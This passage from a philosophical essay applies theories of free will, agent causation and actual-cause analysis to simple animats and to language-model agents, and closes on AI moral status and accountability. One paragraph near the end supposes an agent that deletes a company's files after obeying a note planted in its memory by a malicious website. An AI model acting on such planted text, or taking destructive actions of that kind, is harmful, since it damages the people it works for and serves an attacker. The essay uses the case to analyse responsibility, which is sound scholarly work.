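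Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies the same conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a way to carry out plans. His two cases are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and a fictional military drone. He concludes that both have "functional free will", because we have to assume it to understand and predict what they do.

This assumption adds little for the two animats. The 64 rows of a transition matrix predict every movement, while "It wants to catch small blocks" only describes their success. A case for free will could be made for either animat only if describing it in terms of goals explained something that the matrix left unclear. Integration is also irrelevant to whether that case can be made.

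Causal analysis could help test List's condition of control. Suppose that one of an animat's hidden units is on whenever the block is small, and an observer calls this state a belief about the block. If the unit never helps to cause the animat's movements, the supposed belief doesn't control anything, however well it matches the world. Calculating actual causes would show this. The hidden share alone would not, because it counts all hidden units regardless of what their states represent.

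Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari, in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, object that List conflates functional autonomy with the kind of free will that makes someone responsible. List's defense is that courts look for ordinary choice and control when they hold people responsible, and require nothing more mysterious. But courts apply this standard to adult humans, who share much else, and the dispute about machines is over whether choice and control are enough without the rest.

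### Eight criteria for agent causation

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, ask when an organism as a whole causes what it does, as opposed to its surroundings, one of its parts, or the particles it consists of. They give eight criteria, all of them necessary and all matters of degree. Applied to the two animats, the criteria give roughly these results:

| Criterion | Feed-forward animat | Integrated animat |
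|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy: works to stay distinct from its surroundings | No | No |
| Persistence: keeps its own organization going | No | No |
| Endogenous activity: starts activity from within | Little, since without loops its activity soon settles when its sensors stay constant | Possible, since a loop can sustain activity |
| Holistic integration: its parts constrain one another | No | Slight, between two hidden units |
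| Low-level indeterminacy: its smallest parts don't fix what happens next | No | No |
| Multiple realizability: different detailed states have the same effect | In a simple way | In a simple way |
| Historicity: its past explains why it responds as it does | Yes, through selection | Yes, through selection |
| Agent-level normativity: things are good or bad for the whole | Partly, since selection acts on the whole animat | Partly, for the same reason |

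Neither animat qualifies, but the integrated one comes slightly closer. Integration can therefore matter to agency even for someone who rejects IIT's account of consciousness. Potter and Mitchell say that an agent's reasons don't have to be conscious, and mostly aren't. List also reports that Keith Farnsworth thinks the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is that they aren't "a Kantian whole", a system whose parts exist for and by means of one another.

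Potter and Mitchell doubt that any single number could measure agency, and they say that system-wide integration could not. As part of their criterion of historicity, they distinguish a triggering cause, which sets off a response, from a structuring cause, which explains why the system responds in that way. An active sensor may trigger a step to the right, but thousands of generations of selection explain why the sensor's signal has that effect. The causal analysis of animats starts from a finished transition matrix, so it finds only triggering causes.

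The criterion of indeterminacy is harder to accept for artificial systems. An animat would come closer to meeting it if its gates made random errors, but it is unclear why those errors should make it more of an agent. Potter and Mitchell reply in effect that indeterminacy leaves room for higher-level causes but isn't enough to create them. However, different detailed states can also have the same effect in a deterministic network.

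### Causal strength without Φ

The calculation of α doesn't involve Φ, so someone who thinks IIT is wrong about consciousness can still accept that one sensor and three hidden units caused the published animat to move at time step 15. The debatable features of the calculation, such as equal weighting and the limit of one cause per occurrence, should be judged by how well they handle cases of causation, even though they were inspired by IIT's principles.

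Similarly, *Only what exists can cause*, a paper by proponents of IIT, denies that a rock is a cause in the strict sense but accepts that a causal analysis of the crash would be meaningful. By the same reasoning, one could calculate the causes of an output in a simulated neural network even if the network doesn't exist for itself. The result would explain a mechanism but leave open whether the system is conscious.

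### The cost of computing causes

Every added unit roughly doubles the number of candidate causes. An animat has at most 63, but a network with 28 units has about 268 million, and one with 300 has about $2\times10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Large language models contain millions of artificial neurons. Albantakis notes that Φ is even harder to calculate, because the numbers of states, subsystems and partitions all grow exponentially.

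The University of Wisconsin's Center for Sleep and Consciousness says that the full analysis works only for rather small networks, which it wants to use to develop approximations. An example on its website is an iris classifier whose input is a string of 10 bits, with four examples to choose from. The program shows the strength of selected links and each neuron's average contribution to the output for each class of flower. The neurons have continuous activations, but the analysis treats every value above zero as on and every other value as off, so a barely active neuron counts the same as a strongly active one.

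Researchers have made more progress with the Halpern–Pearl definition. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, find every minimal cause of a network's prediction when its inputs form a causal model of up to 28 variables. Each variable can be part of the candidate cause, stay fixed at its actual value, or follow its usual rule, so 28 variables give $3^{28}$ (about $2.3\times10^{13}$) combinations. Their algorithm rules out many combinations at once and finishes within three minutes. The causes it finds are features of the input, such as a loan applicant's high expenses. The method doesn't look for causes inside the network, so it can't show to what extent a prediction was caused from within.

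*Searching for Actual Causes* presents algorithms that are faster but not guaranteed to be exact. One of them splits the problem into smaller ones. In a model of ten attackers trying to steal a cryptographic key, with over 100 variables, it found the full set of causes in just over a second. This algorithm relies on knowing how the variables are connected. In tests on small random models, it found exactly the right causes every time when the connections were correct, but in only 40% of models when up to one real connection per variable was missing. Spurious connections slowed the search but did not make it less accurate. For an AI system whose connections are uncertain, it would therefore be safer to include too many than too few.

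Faster algorithms wouldn't remove every difficulty with α. Suppose an artificial neuron switches on when at least 501 of its 1,000 inputs are on, and 600 are on. By the theorem about threshold units, the cause is a set of 501 active inputs, so no search is needed. But more than $10^{100}$ such sets tie, and the definition doesn't specify which one is the cause. If some inputs come from sensors and others from inside the network, the hidden share is also undetermined.

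Equal weighting is also harder to defend for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings of ten, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If every string counted equally, the causal strength of a real sentence would depend mostly on how the model responds to gibberish. An animat's matrix also includes states that never occur in play, but they don't outnumber the others by nearly as much.

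### Units and borders in present AI systems

A researcher also has to choose the units. A language model is a pattern of activity in transistors, a network of artificial neurons, and often one module in a larger program. IIT requires physical units that are themselves irreducible, which seems to exclude simulated neurons. A researcher can calculate α at any of these levels, but the answers will differ. At the level of transistors, the cause of an output is the state of a few neighboring transistors, while at the level of modules it might be a plan the system made earlier.

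Even with artificial neurons as the units, depth can inflate the hidden share. When a language model computes its next word, signals pass through many layers in one direction. The direct causes of the output lie in the last layers, so the hidden share is 1 for almost any output. Tracing the causes back doesn't solve the problem. If each of $n$ hidden layers merely copied one bit of the input, every link would have a strength of 1 bit, and the chain would have a hidden share of

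$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With 99 hidden layers that is 0.99, although the input determined everything.

The border of a language-model agent is even less clear, because the agent rereads text it has written, saves notes and uses tools. If the border encloses only the network, a note the agent wrote an hour ago is an external input, like a message from a stranger. If it also encloses stored text, the note is a memory, but so is anything the agent copied from a website. Tools raise the same problem, since a search engine could be a sensor, while a program the agent wrote for itself looks more like part of the agent.

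*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) discusses simulated characters that record their experiences and use the record to plan. It finds a case for considering them genuine agents within their simulated world, because their individual histories shape what they do. That case depends on counting the record as part of the agent. Even then, the record may not govern their actions reliably, because the characters sometimes retrieve the wrong memory or embellish what they know.

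Language models usually draw each word at random from a probability distribution, which adds another complication. If a word has a probability of 0.6 in the actual context and 0.001 on average over all contexts, the context as a whole raises its probability 600-fold, which is 9.2 bits of cause information. But the draw sometimes produces a word that the context made less probable, and then the context as a whole is not a cause of the word. Explaining that word would require adding the random number generator to the network and deciding whether the generator is part of the agent.

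### Moral status and accountability

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues describe two ways an AI system might come to matter morally for its own sake: by being conscious, or by being an agent that sets and pursues its own goals based on its own beliefs and desires. They acknowledge that it is more controversial to hold that such an agent could matter even if it isn't conscious. A system with both capacities would have a much stronger claim to moral consideration.

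According to IIT, an agent has to be conscious, so agency cannot be a separate basis for moral status. The accounts of Kenton, List, and Potter and Mitchell allow that it could be, but they set different standards for agency. A system that adapts when the consequences of its actions change may have no beliefs or desires that could matter morally. Kenton and colleagues designed their definition for analyzing safety, and a company that adjusts its prices satisfies it.

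A high hidden share would add little to the case for moral status. It would show that the immediate causes of an action lay mostly inside a chosen border, but not that the system had a goal or that anything could go well or badly for it. A single unit that relays a sensor's signal to a motor is enough for a hidden share of 1. A low share wouldn't count against moral status either, since a person who pulls a hand away from a hot stove is responding to an external cause and still has interests.

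The origin of an action matters more directly for accountability. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* quotes Martela as saying that free will is a key condition for moral responsibility, though not a sufficient one. The article suggests that responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent itself. A high hidden share wouldn't justify that. Suppose an agent deletes a company's files because of a note in its memory that came from a malicious website it visited weeks before. If stored text counts as internal, the hidden share of the deletion could be close to 1, even though an attacker planned it.

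Tracing the causal chain back to the website would be more useful to an investigator, but it would not show whether the developer should have trained the agent to ignore such notes. That depends on how the agent came to respond as it did and on what the developer could have foreseen, and the transition matrix contains neither piece of information.
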